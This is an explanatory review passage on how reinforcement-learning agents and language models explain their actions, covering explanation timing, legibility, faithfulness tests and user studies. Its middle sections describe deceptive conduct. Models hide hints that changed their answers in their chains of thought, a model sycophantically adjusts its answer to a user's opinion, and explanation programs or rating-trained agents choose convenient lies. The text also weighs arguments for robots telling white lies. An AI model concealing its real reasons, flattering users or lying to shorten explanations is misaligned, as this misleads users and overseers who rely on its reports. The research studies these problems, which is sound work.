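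Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the language model, GPT-4.1-mini, had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether its summaries of the answers were accurate. Newer models would probably misinterpret fewer questions, but they wouldn't provide any more information about why a learning agent acts as it does. The system works because a separate program can calculate exactly which goals conflict. An agent with an unreadable policy first needs an equivalent source of answers.

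### All at once, step by step or on request

An agent can explain its whole plan before it starts, but the user then has to remember everything until it becomes relevant. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, split an explanation into parts and deliver each just before the step it explains. But a later part may make an earlier step look wrong again. In one version of their method, each part must keep all the robot's actions so far consistent with what the person would expect. A second version requires only the next action to make sense, and a third accepts any equally good plan that begins in the same way.

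The researchers recruited 150 people to supervise a simulated Mars rover while also solving puzzles. The instructions left out some facts, such as that the rover has limited storage and must calibrate its camera. Participants had to say which of the rover's 30 actions were questionable. The 30 included two random actions the researchers had inserted.

| When participants got the explanation | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
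|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| In random pieces along the way | 75% | 8.8 |
| Just before the steps it explained (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

Participants also found the step-by-step explanations less demanding. The poor result for random pieces matters most, because it shows that breaking up an explanation doesn't help unless each piece comes at the right moment. The analysis included only the 94 people who caught both random actions, so the scores mostly reflect how rarely people doubted sensible actions. This also means that the step-by-step groups hadn't simply stopped checking. The three versions did not differ significantly.

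Some explanations can't be split. The user in the kitchen needs to hear about both the can and the ice before the robot's first move makes sense. A fact that explains only a later step, such as why the robot will choose a particular cup, can wait.

When several facts have to be given together, their order still matters. Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, suggest that people revise their plans after each new fact, and that a good order keeps these revisions small. If the robot mentions the empty refrigerator first, the user's expectation changes from the refrigerator to the shop and then to the pantry. If it mentions the ice first, the user still expects a trip to the refrigerator and changes their mind only once, after the second fact.

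The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to learn people's preferred order from examples of how they explained hazards to someone trapped in a building. They then told new participants about the hazards in a simulated nuclear plant and asked them for a safe route. With the learned order, 26 of 27 people found the correct route, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order and 8 of 12 when hazards were ordered by distance from the start. The difference between the learned and random orders could easily be chance, so the better evidence is that people found the learned order significantly less demanding.

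An agent that explains only on request avoids interrupting anyone, but the user has to notice there is something to ask about. Someone in another room won't know that the robot has gone to the shop. Sakai and Nagai add that an agent needn't explain something the user isn't interested in, and should wait if the user is busy with something important. They propose treating "explain" as one more action the agent can choose, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the right moments. What the agent learns would depend heavily on the reward. The robot would learn to say nothing, for example, if designers penalised interruptions and otherwise rewarded it only for bringing the drink.

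### Choosing a form for each user

In *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020) treat choosing explanations as a reinforcement learning task. The state is the user's measured understanding, the action is the next explanation, and the reward is how well the user can then predict the system.

They tested the idea with a network that distinguishes two similar Japanese characters. In each of five rounds, participants saw an explanation, predicted how the network would label 12 images, and rated their satisfaction with the explanation. The explanations were either saliency maps or prototypes, which are typical examples. Each covered one kind of result, defined by which character the images showed and whether the network had labelled them correctly. The program picked the kind of result that the participant had predicted worst in the previous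 round. In one version, it also picked the form of explanation the participant had found more satisfying.

Across three experiments with 488 participants, some of whom didn't finish, Yeung and colleagues' method worked better on average than choosing at random when the program could use prototypes, either alone or with saliency maps. With saliency maps alone, it made no clear difference. Results varied widely between people, and the researchers say only that their method "may" help.

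The program also didn't learn, because the researchers had fixed its rules in advance. Learning them would require many more people, since each person provides only a few rounds of feedback. Only one of the three versions chose between forms of explanation, and the others chose what to explain next. Sakai and Nagai cite this work as a way to choose how to present an explanation, but it is better evidence for checking what a user has misunderstood than for tailoring pictures and words to their tastes.

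Sakai and Nagai argue that the same content can build or damage trust depending on how the robot delivers it. They suggest that a robot might express regret when it has to do something the user dislikes. Sreedharan and colleagues mention several studies in which people did better at a task when a computer interface showed appropriate emotion. They also mention the theory that Clippy, Microsoft's old office assistant, failed partly because it smiled smugly at people who were struggling.

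"Sorry, the refrigerator is empty" gives the user a little more information than "The refrigerator is empty", because the apology acknowledges that they wanted something else. But it could also make a poor explanation easier to accept. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to vary the tone while keeping the content the same, and measure both what people understood and how they felt.

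### Acting so that nobody has to ask

A robot can sometimes avoid the need for an explanation by moving in a way that makes its intentions obvious. Anca Dragan and colleagues, whose work Sakai and Nagai describe, designed routes that let people infer a robot's goal from the start. Such behaviour is called legible, whereas predictable behaviour is what someone who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict. If the shortest path to the pantry runs past the refrigerator, people who know the robot is going to the pantry would expect it to take that path, but swinging wide at the beginning would show sooner that it isn't going to the refrigerator.

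The wider path is also longer, so the robot gives up some efficiency to avoid having to explain itself. A designer can calculate whether this is worthwhile by giving each fact a communication cost w and minimising

w × number of facts stated + extra cost of the plan

In the earlier kitchen example, the pantry plan cost 7 and the trip to the shop cost 30. Suppose opening the refrigerator on the way adds 1. The user then sees the empty shelf, so the robot needs to mention only the ice. If the robot then goes to the shop, as a user who doesn't know about the ice would expect, it doesn't have to say anything.

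| What the robot does | Facts stated | Extra plan cost | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 5 | Total if w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the pantry | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Opens the refrigerator, then goes to the pantry | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 31 |
| Opens the refrigerator, then goes to the shop | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

When talking is easy, the robot should take the best route and explain it. When talking is moderately difficult, perhaps because the user is on the phone, it should show them the empty shelf and mention only the ice. It should go to the shop silently only if communication is almost impossible.

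This calculation covers only one errand. A user who learns once that there is usually ice in the freezer will also understand later trips to the pantry, while a robot that relies on detours has to make one every time. Explanation is therefore better for facts that stay true. Opening the refrigerator door may work just as well for the can, since it may be gone by the afternoon.

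## Is the explanation true of what the agent did?

An explanation can be short, well timed and easy to follow, and still be false. Sakai and Nagai's four requirements all concern what the user comes to understand. Their equation holds once the user expects the robot's plan, whatever the robot said to create that expectation.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, show that a false explanation can even beat a true one. In their example, a robot inside a damaged building reports to a supervisor outside. The supervisor asks for a photo of the swimming pool and wonders why the robot is taking such a long way round. Any of these answers would make the long route look best:

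| What the robot tells the supervisor | Facts stated | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubble blocks the way in two places | 2 | Yes |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | No |
| Rubble blocks that door | 1 | No |

A program that looks for the shortest explanation will choose one of the lies unless its designers restrict it to statements that match the robot's own model, as Chakraborti and colleagues do. Lies take more computation to find, but that is a weak safeguard on a fast computer. If the two models contain 20 facts between them and differ on three, the program has 8 sets of true corrections to search, compared with over a million combinations if the robot may invent things.

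A true statement can be a false explanation if the fact it states did not affect what the agent did. Suppose the drink robot trained in a house where the refrigerator was always empty, and learned to go to the pantry without checking. Today the brother has taken the last can, and the robot explains its trip to the pantry by saying "The refrigerator is empty." This is true and new to the user, and it makes the trip look sensible, but the robot would have gone to the pantry anyway. A user who believes the explanation will wrongly expect the robot to go to the refrigerator once someone restocks it.

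### How to test an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the action. This is hard to read directly from a network. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes that researchers therefore mostly test behaviour.

One way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause. Someone puts a can in the refrigerator, leaves everything else as it was, and repeats the request. If the robot still goes to the pantry, the empty shelf probably was not why it went there the first time. The test can mislead if a second cause would have produced the same behavior. A robot that turned away because the shelf was empty might still turn away from a full one if a chair was blocking the door, so the tester has to move the chair too.

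The other test is to use the explanation to predict what the agent will do in new situations, and count how often the prediction is right. A wrong explanation can still predict well by coincidence. If the brother always leaves the hall light on when he takes the last can, a rule about the light will predict the robot's trips well until he changes his habits. Switching the light off by hand would show that the robot isn't responding to it.

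### Reasons borrowed from people

Some systems are not designed to give faithful explanations. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues developed the idea in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019). They had 60 people play Frogger, pausing the game for ten seconds after each move so that the player could say why they had made it. This produced over 2,000 moves with reasons, which they used to train a neural network to generate similar reasons from the board, the frog's position, its latest move and the lives it had left. One version received only the 49 squares around the frog as input, and another received the whole board.

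Nothing from the agent's policy enters this network, so two agents that make the same move on the same board will get the same rationale, even if one was dodging a car and the other always moves right. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process", and suggest adding other methods when someone needs a more technical account.

A group of 128 people rated rationales for five moves on how convincing, human-like and helpful they seemed. Both versions scored higher than remarks picked at random from the players' commentary, and lower than the best human remarks. Another 65 people compared the two versions directly. They preferred the whole-board version by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 for explaining a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for explaining an unexpected action.

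These studies could not have tested faithfulness, because the moves came from human players and there was no learned policy for the rationales to describe. People's preference for the whole-board version is also a concern, because its rationales can mention more things that could not have influenced the move. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a Q-learning agent plays Frogger well when it sees only a limited area around the frog, so a whole-board rationale for such an agent could cite a log that the agent never saw.

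### Turning sentences back into rules

A language model can narrate another agent's policy more fluently than Ehsan and colleagues' network could. If it receives only the state and the action, though, it has to guess the reason in the same way. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, start from records of the agent's behaviour instead, and check the text that comes out:

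1. A language model turns the user's question, such as "When will you tilt the antenna up?", into a database query. The query retrieves the matching steps from about 10,000 recorded ones.
2. A program converts each measurement into a level such as "low" or "high", groups similar states, and finds the conditions that the common states in each group share.
3. A template puts those conditions into a sentence.
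4. To check the sentences, the program turns the conditions for every action into rules. Where several actions fit, the rules favour the one the agent took most often under those conditions.

The language model interprets the question but does not write the answer. Terra and colleagues tried using three models to write answers and found that the models left out some of the information and described the rest poorly.

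The researchers applied the framework to LunarLander, Mountain Car, CartPole (in which a cart balances a pole) and a simulated mobile network whose agents tilt antennas. They also turned the output of Hayes and Shah's method into rules. The table shows how many of the agents' recorded actions the rules reproduced when each measurement had only two levels, averaged over several settings.

| Task | Hayes and Shah's method | Terra and colleagues' method |
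|---|---|---|
| CartPole | no explanation | 73.2% |
| LunarLander | 42.8% | 41.4% |
| Mountain Car | no explanation | 75.1% |
| Antennas | 72.0% | 72.6% |

Hayes and Shah's method produced nothing for two of the tasks because every combination of levels occurred, so it could not rule out any condition. The LunarLander result is more troubling because the sentences were readable, but someone who relied on them would have been wrong about most of the agent's actions.

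Using five levels instead of two raised Terra and colleagues' average across all the tasks from 74.7% to 80.2%, but lengthened the explanations from about 15 conditions to 20. After further tuning, the rules for Mountain Car reached 93.7%.

The researchers also let the rules control three of the simulations and the antennas. The rules got the car up the hill in some runs but did badly at CartPole and LunarLander, where a few mistakes at critical moments can ruin the result. As with other surrogates, good performance doesn't prove that the rules describe the agent accurately. In the antenna task, the original agent averaged a reward of 0.554 per step. Rules that reproduced 80.2% of its actions averaged 0.505, while rules that reproduced only 70.4% averaged 0.544.

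Terra and colleagues generated and scored the explanations on the same records, so the percentages measure how well the text fits past behaviour, not how well it predicts new behaviour. They also did not intervene on any of the conditions, so a sentence about low interference may describe what usually accompanies an upward tilt without identifying its cause.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

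A language model trained by reinforcement learning usually writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. The same network produces both, so the reasoning could in principle be faithful. The usual test intervenes on the question:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
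3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, when hints changed a model's answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often to earn reward, the model mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. A reward for the final answer gives a model no incentive to report how it got there.

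Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to size. The kind of hint made a large difference too:

| What the hint said | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
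| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests three reasons for the gap: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his criterion for acknowledgement was broader. The rate also depends on the judge. A second method, which looked for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For one model it gave 98.9%, where the main judge gave 68.3%. No single percentage can therefore measure how faithful a model is, although by either method every model left out the hint at least some of the time.

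Many users see only the final answer. By a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. But the prompt was to select an answer, not to explain it, so the gap is weak evidence of what the models would have written if a user had asked why.

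Planted hints also reveal only one kind of unfaithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for other kinds in ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that can't both have that answer, and argues for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

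### Training models to report accurately

If rewarding only the answer doesn't produce faithful reasoning, developers can reward faithfulness too. Hase and Potts (2026) use the prediction test as a training signal in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning on a question with a hint and predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then favours reasoning that led to correct predictions and discourages the rest.

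In one set of questions, about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influential hints that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, the model had to judge whether someone had been wrong to eat their husband's last donut, and the user had added that they thought not. Before training, the model noted this opinion but defended "no" as a moral judgement. After training, it still gave in to the user and answered "no", but its explanation showed that it was doing so. It argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

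The improvement was narrow. On more varied changes to the questions, such as asking about different entities, the simulator's accuracy rose by at most about two percentage points. The method also barely improved the detection of hints against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts scored detection by multiplying the share of influential hints caught by the share of harmless ones correctly not flagged, then taking the square root. This score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

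Explanations that were once true of an agent may also become false as it keeps learning. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to state how its answer would change if a particular cue were removed from the question. The training examples all described the model's original behaviour, and a penalty discouraged its ordinary answers from drifting, though they still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation still matched its new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases across three tasks. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

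Guo and colleagues then copied the network's internal activity from one question into another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects were correlated at r = 0.89, compared with r = 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence of faithfulness than matching words, since it suggests that the explanation draws on the activity that produces the answer. However, the researchers chose the cue in advance, so a drink robot with this training might correctly answer "Would you have come here if there had been a can in the refrigerator?" but still be unable to select which fact to mention when the user asks "Why the pantry?"

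OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. In the researchers' account of the incentive, quoted by Willison (2026), the model produces a second output, the confession, which is rewarded only for honesty, and it keeps whatever reward it earned on the task. For example, if cheating earns 10 and an honest confession earns 1, the model gets 11 by confessing. If it had to give back the 10, it would do better to stay silent. The researchers present the benefit as a hypothesis, and the method still needs a reliable way to judge whether a confession is honest.

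### Simplifying, leaving things out and lying

Sakai and Nagai use two imagined robots to consider whether an agent should always give its real reasons. The first solves a hard mathematics problem with a complex formula, then explains the solution with a diagram the user can follow. They see little harm in this. The second breaks a cup, buys a new one, and says it did so because the old cup was dirty or because today is the user's birthday. They expect most people would be furious to find out the truth.

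The robot could talk about the new cup in three ways:

| | What the robot says | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | "I dropped the old one." | Nothing, unless the user needs to know how its grip failed |
| Omission | "We were one cup short." | True, but hides why |
| Falsehood | "The old one was dirty." | Dirt had nothing to do with it |

The simplification gives the real cause in terms the user can act on, for instance by keeping the robot away from the good glasses. The omission would pass a simple intervention test, since the robot would not have bought a cup if there had been enough, but it gives the user no reason to protect the glasses. The birthday story could be false even if today is the user's birthday, because the false part is the claim that the birthday was the robot's reason. The diagram shows why the answer is right, not how the robot found it, so it misleads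 only if the robot presents it as its own method.

Sreedharan and colleagues define lying as communicating what the agent knows to be false, but acknowledge that the term could also cover reasons reconstructed after the fact. *Truthful AI* (2021) adds the "negligent falsehood", a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. That category suits made-up rationales better, because a network that never received the agent's reasons can't know that it is misstating them.

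An agent that builds a model of its user could use it to lie deliberately. "Once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it", Kambhampati told ASU News in *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019). He also described white lies as part of society's "lubricant". The argument for allowing such lies is that they may help a team when time or communication is short. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about a rescue after an earthquake. In one scenario, a rescuer falsely tells a teammate that a door is blocked, because describing all the rubble would take longer.

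Opinion was divided across the scenarios, and most people were clearly for or against. About 60% approved of the lie about the door when the deceived teammate was a robot. When the teammate was human, people no longer tended to approve once they learned that the teammate would probably find out. People were much more accepting of a true but simplified description of the building, even though it had not been used in the planning. Only 15% objected when one human teammate gave it to another, and support was higher still when a robot gave it.

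The survey is a poor guide to how users would feel about being deceived, because two of the three groups imagined giving the false information themselves and the third judged a robot that gave it to someone else. The statements also included a justification, such as that the lie "achieves the purpose of the explanation more effectively".

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare deception by AI agents with deception in medicine. An ancient Greek text advised doctors to conceal most things from their patients, but both doctors and patients now support this less. The longer version of the paper adds placebos, which work only while patients trust their doctors. Each deception that people discover weakens that trust, which the philosopher Sissela Bok calls cumulative harm. A household robot would be especially vulnerable to this harm because it explains itself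 to the same few people every day. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either leave deception out or get people's consent beforehand, though they expect even consent to affect the relationship.

The example of the supervisor outside the damaged building shows why omissions are easier to forgive than lies. The robot gives two true facts but doesn't mention that a wall beside the pool has collapsed. When the supervisor hears of this later and asks why the robot didn't come in that way, the robot can add that rubble blocks that route too. If it had lied about the door, the supervisor might have sent a crew to clear a doorway that was already open. A robot therefore shouldn't lie to shorten an explanation, but it can leave out details as long as the user can ask for them and isn't likely to do harm without them.

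An agent that learns to explain itself from users' approval can learn to lie without anyone programming it to. If "the old one was dirty" earns better ratings than "I dropped it", ordinary reinforcement learning will favour the lie, unless the reward also depends on a test of whether dirt would have changed what the agent did. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that, omissions aside, an agent lies only if someone programs it to. This is true of a planner whose engineers wrote its search procedure, but not of an agent trained on ratings alone.

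## Do explanations help people predict and correct agents?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the drink robot's user predict what it will do or correct its mistakes. Researchers can only find out by testing people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study.

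### What researchers can measure

The easiest method is a questionnaire that asks people how satisfied they are with an explanation, how well they understand it, or how much they trust the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the answers reveal people's opinions of an explanation but not whether it works. They want researchers to measure its "actionability", meaning its ability to change what people do. Most of the measures they suggest are tasks with right and wrong answers:

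| What people have to do | Example with the drink robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will it turn left or right at the kitchen door? | The answer may be easy to guess, and one step reveals little about a long task |
| Identify the overall goal | Does it want a cold drink, any drink or a short walk? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Predict the next subgoal | Will it fetch ice next? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a subgoal |
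| Say what would change its action | Would it still go to the pantry if there were a can in the refrigerator? | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
| Work with the agent | How many guests can the user and robot serve in an hour? | A team can do well without explanations |

Researchers can also plant a fault and see whether people find it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a simulated car that drives normally until a trigger, such as being in a particular lane above another car, and then tries to crash. Participants look for the trigger with an interactive tool or with HIGHLIGHTS clips. In the reverse world model trial, people similarly had to find out why an agent had failed. Another option is to measure how quickly people find errors, though Gyevnar and Towers warn that response times are noisy. In *Overseeing Agents Without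 Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people were faster at finding errors made by computer-operating language models when they had a new display of the models' progress.

The choice of measure limits which explanations researchers can test. If researchers ask people to predict an agent's next action, the explanation can't include that action. Similarly, if an explanation includes what would have made a robot go to the refrigerator, researchers can't use that as a test question.

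Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people can do by guessing. Even with that group, a questionnaire can make an empty explanation look successful. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none. They gave people chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group got useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", and another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous". People found both kinds about equally satisfying, but only the useful ones improved their play in later puzzles.

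Questionnaires are still useful. Gyevnar and Towers point out that people's opinions affect whether they adopt a system, and that researchers need to know whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. This match matters because someone who confidently misunderstands a robot may be worse off than someone who received no explanation.

### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

Towers and colleagues tested both accuracy and confidence. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

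- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while a pill's effect has turned it blue.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent learns to die quickly.

They then recruited 100 people online. For each question, participants saw a game situation with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, then rated how well they had understood that kind.

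| What the explanation showed | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 correct | Average self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| A saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

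People who guessed would get 25% of answers right on average, and about five in 100 would get at least three right. Only the video produced results clearly better than guessing for every agent. It worked best for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5%), which people often mistook for the hunter.

With the reward forecasts, people did better than guessing mainly because of one agent. Only the agent that tried to die expected negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs, and 50.5% did. For the other three agents, accuracy was close to chance. The sentences about the next action seemed to help people identify the agent that tried to survive, with 46.5% correct. But people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers to these questions, so they would have been right about that agent fairly often regardless of the sentences.

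When people used the saliency maps to identify each agent's goal, their most common answer was wrong for all four agents. They thought the agent eating dots was hunting ghosts, for example, and that the agent trying to die was eating dots. A map might highlight a ghost because the agent is running away from it, chasing it or trying to get caught. Viewers have to guess the reason, and will probably base the guess on what they would do near a ghost. Towers and colleagues conclude that these maps can work only if the parts of the screen that people think matter for a given goal are the parts the network relies on.

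That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a consistent error is weaker than it looks. If everyone had guessed at random, there would have been roughly a 32% chance that the correct goal was not the most common answer for any of the four agents. The clearest sign of a real misreading comes from the agent that tried to die, for which 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots", compared with about 25 expected from guessing.

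People were also far too confident in their answers. Across all four kinds of explanation, they felt confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only about 38% of those 859 were right. With the sentences about the next action, "very confident" answers were right 20.8% of the time. Ratings of understanding were also a poor guide to accuracy. People rated those sentences almost the same as the videos, which were nearly twice as effective, and rated the reward forecasts lowest, although the forecasts came second for accuracy.

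The comparison favours explanations that look ahead, because saliency maps and sentences about the next action were not meant to reveal a long-term goal. Towers had also helped to develop the two methods that did best. The study had no group without explanations, although a plain description of the next action is close to the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers suggest. Some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them. These objections apply less to the finding about self-ratings, because it compares the same people's opinions with their answers.

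### When a full explanation is worse than none

An explanation can also contain too much. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that don't learn. Their programmers write down their goals, their beliefs and the plans available to them in a tree. One of his examples is an agent that wants coffee:

```
Get coffee (choose one)
    from the kitchen
        get a staff card (choose one)
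            take own card
            borrow a colleague's card
        go to the kitchen and get the coffee
    from Ann's office, if Ann is there
    from the shop, if the agent has money
```

If the agent takes its own card and someone asks why, a full explanation includes six reasons: the agent wants kitchen coffee, it has its own card, a staff card is available, Ann is out, it prefers its own card to a colleague's, and it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

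If the person asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program finds the point where those two options split. Both options involve getting coffee from the kitchen, so the program drops every reason for choosing the kitchen. The remaining reasons are that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it. The program also leaves out what made earlier steps possible, on the assumption that people ask about the first step that surprised them. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the program keeps any reason that would explain the choice over at least one possible alternative.

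Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. When full explanations had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length no matter how long the full one was.

He then surveyed people online about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. Participants read three scenarios for each machine with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

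In two scenarios, people who got a full explanation were significantly less likely to believe the machine had done the right thing than people who got none (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). In one, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and explained that the first side was ready, that it wanted to cook pancakes, that it wanted to make pancakes, and that it had a spatula. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. In the other, a drone with a low battery had accepted a request to guide a rescuer but headed for a charging station. It explained, in part, that it had "not received any new requests", which readers could easily have taken as a contradiction, so clumsy wording may account for part of the difference.

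Oddly, these were also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation when they saw it beside the contrastive one. For the pancake, the contrastive explanation was only "I have a spatula". The program treated tossing the pancake as the alternative people had in mind, so it left out the fact that the first side was ready. Short explanations work only if the agent identifies that alternative correctly.

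That lesson applies to learned policies too, but the method is hard to transfer to them. Winikoff's tree separates what an agent couldn't do from what it preferred not to do. Ann was out, for example, whereas shop coffee was available but less attractive. A Q-value, such as the drink robot's 4.6 for trying the refrigerator first, combines feasibility and preference in one number. A hierarchical policy with named skills would provide some of the tree's branches, but not the conditions for choosing between them.

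Winikoff suggests building a graph of an agent's observed behaviour and using it to attribute beliefs and intentions to the agent. Other researchers have already done this for plain "why" questions. The graph is only a stand-in for the agent, so someone would have to check that the attributed beliefs affect what the agent does. The survey measured only people's opinions, so it can't show whether the explanations would help them predict an agent.

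### Getting better corrections from people

A user who understands what a robot has got wrong should be able to teach it better. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* with a robot arm that learns to carry a mug across a table. A person demonstrates the task by moving the arm, and the robot infers a reward from the paths the person chooses.

Suppose the mug stays upright in every demonstration, but its distance from a laptop varies widely. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the mug. The researchers represent the difference like this:

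probability of a path ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ )

For each feature i, such as distance from the laptop, φᵢ is the feature's total along the path. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about the feature, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. If βᵢ is 0, the feature drops out of the formula whatever the value of θᵢ, so no one can tell from the demonstrations whether the person cares about it.

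The program compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with simulations where an agent does or doesn't try to control that feature. It then names the likely gap, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assigns a high β to the feature it named and a low β to the others.

Twelve people took part in the user study with a real robot arm. Each gave demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out the task as it currently understood it, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. Merker and colleagues measured how the reward for the robot's chosen paths changed, normalised by the range of possible rewards.

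| What people received first | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A demonstration by the robot | −0.016 |
| The name of the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but most of the advantage came from how the program used the demonstrations. The program applied the special β values only in the explanation condition, where it had asked people to concentrate on one feature. The differences were no longer significant when the researchers applied these values in all three conditions. Without the special values, the reward fell by 0.017 even with explanations.

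People changed what they demonstrated. After hearing the explanation, nearly all said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas after watching the robot they often picked the wrong one. The study gives good evidence that an explanation can direct people's attention, but only weak evidence that it made their demonstrations more informative in themselves. The explanation may be useful in practice because the robot can use it to interpret what people do next.

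The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers told everyone in advance that the arm should keep the mug upright and low and stay away from the laptop and people, and the robot always named the right feature. If it named a wrong feature, people would demonstrate the wrong thing and the program would give their demonstrations too much weight. Explanations did not significantly reduce the effort people reported, and only five of the 12 preferred them. Another five preferred to watch the robot, because they found it easier to fix a path they had seen.

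Corrections can also make an agent worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people watch an agent collect coloured balls in a grid with lava and mark the moves they would have made differently. The program then offered the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections, and most participants could accept or reject it after seeing the old and new policies side by side. The analysis covered 280 people. A control group got each new policy automatically, and the change improved average performance in only 65% of cases.

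When the new policy was worse overall, people who compared it with the old one on the grid they had just corrected made the right choice 42.0% of the time. Those who saw a grid where the two policies' scores differed most were right 72.7% of the time (p < 0.001). The groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw. A replay of the corrected situation shows people that the agent responded to the correction, but not what else changed. If someone teaches the drink robot to stop checking the refrigerator, a replay of today's trip will look fine, so they also need to see what the robot does after the refrigerator has been restocked.

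Real robots couldn't choose the most revealing situation in quite this way. The program used the true scoring rule to find it, and a robot that had an exact rule for what its user wanted could reject the bad policy itself. A real robot would probably have to look for situations where the two policies behave most differently and let the user judge which is better.

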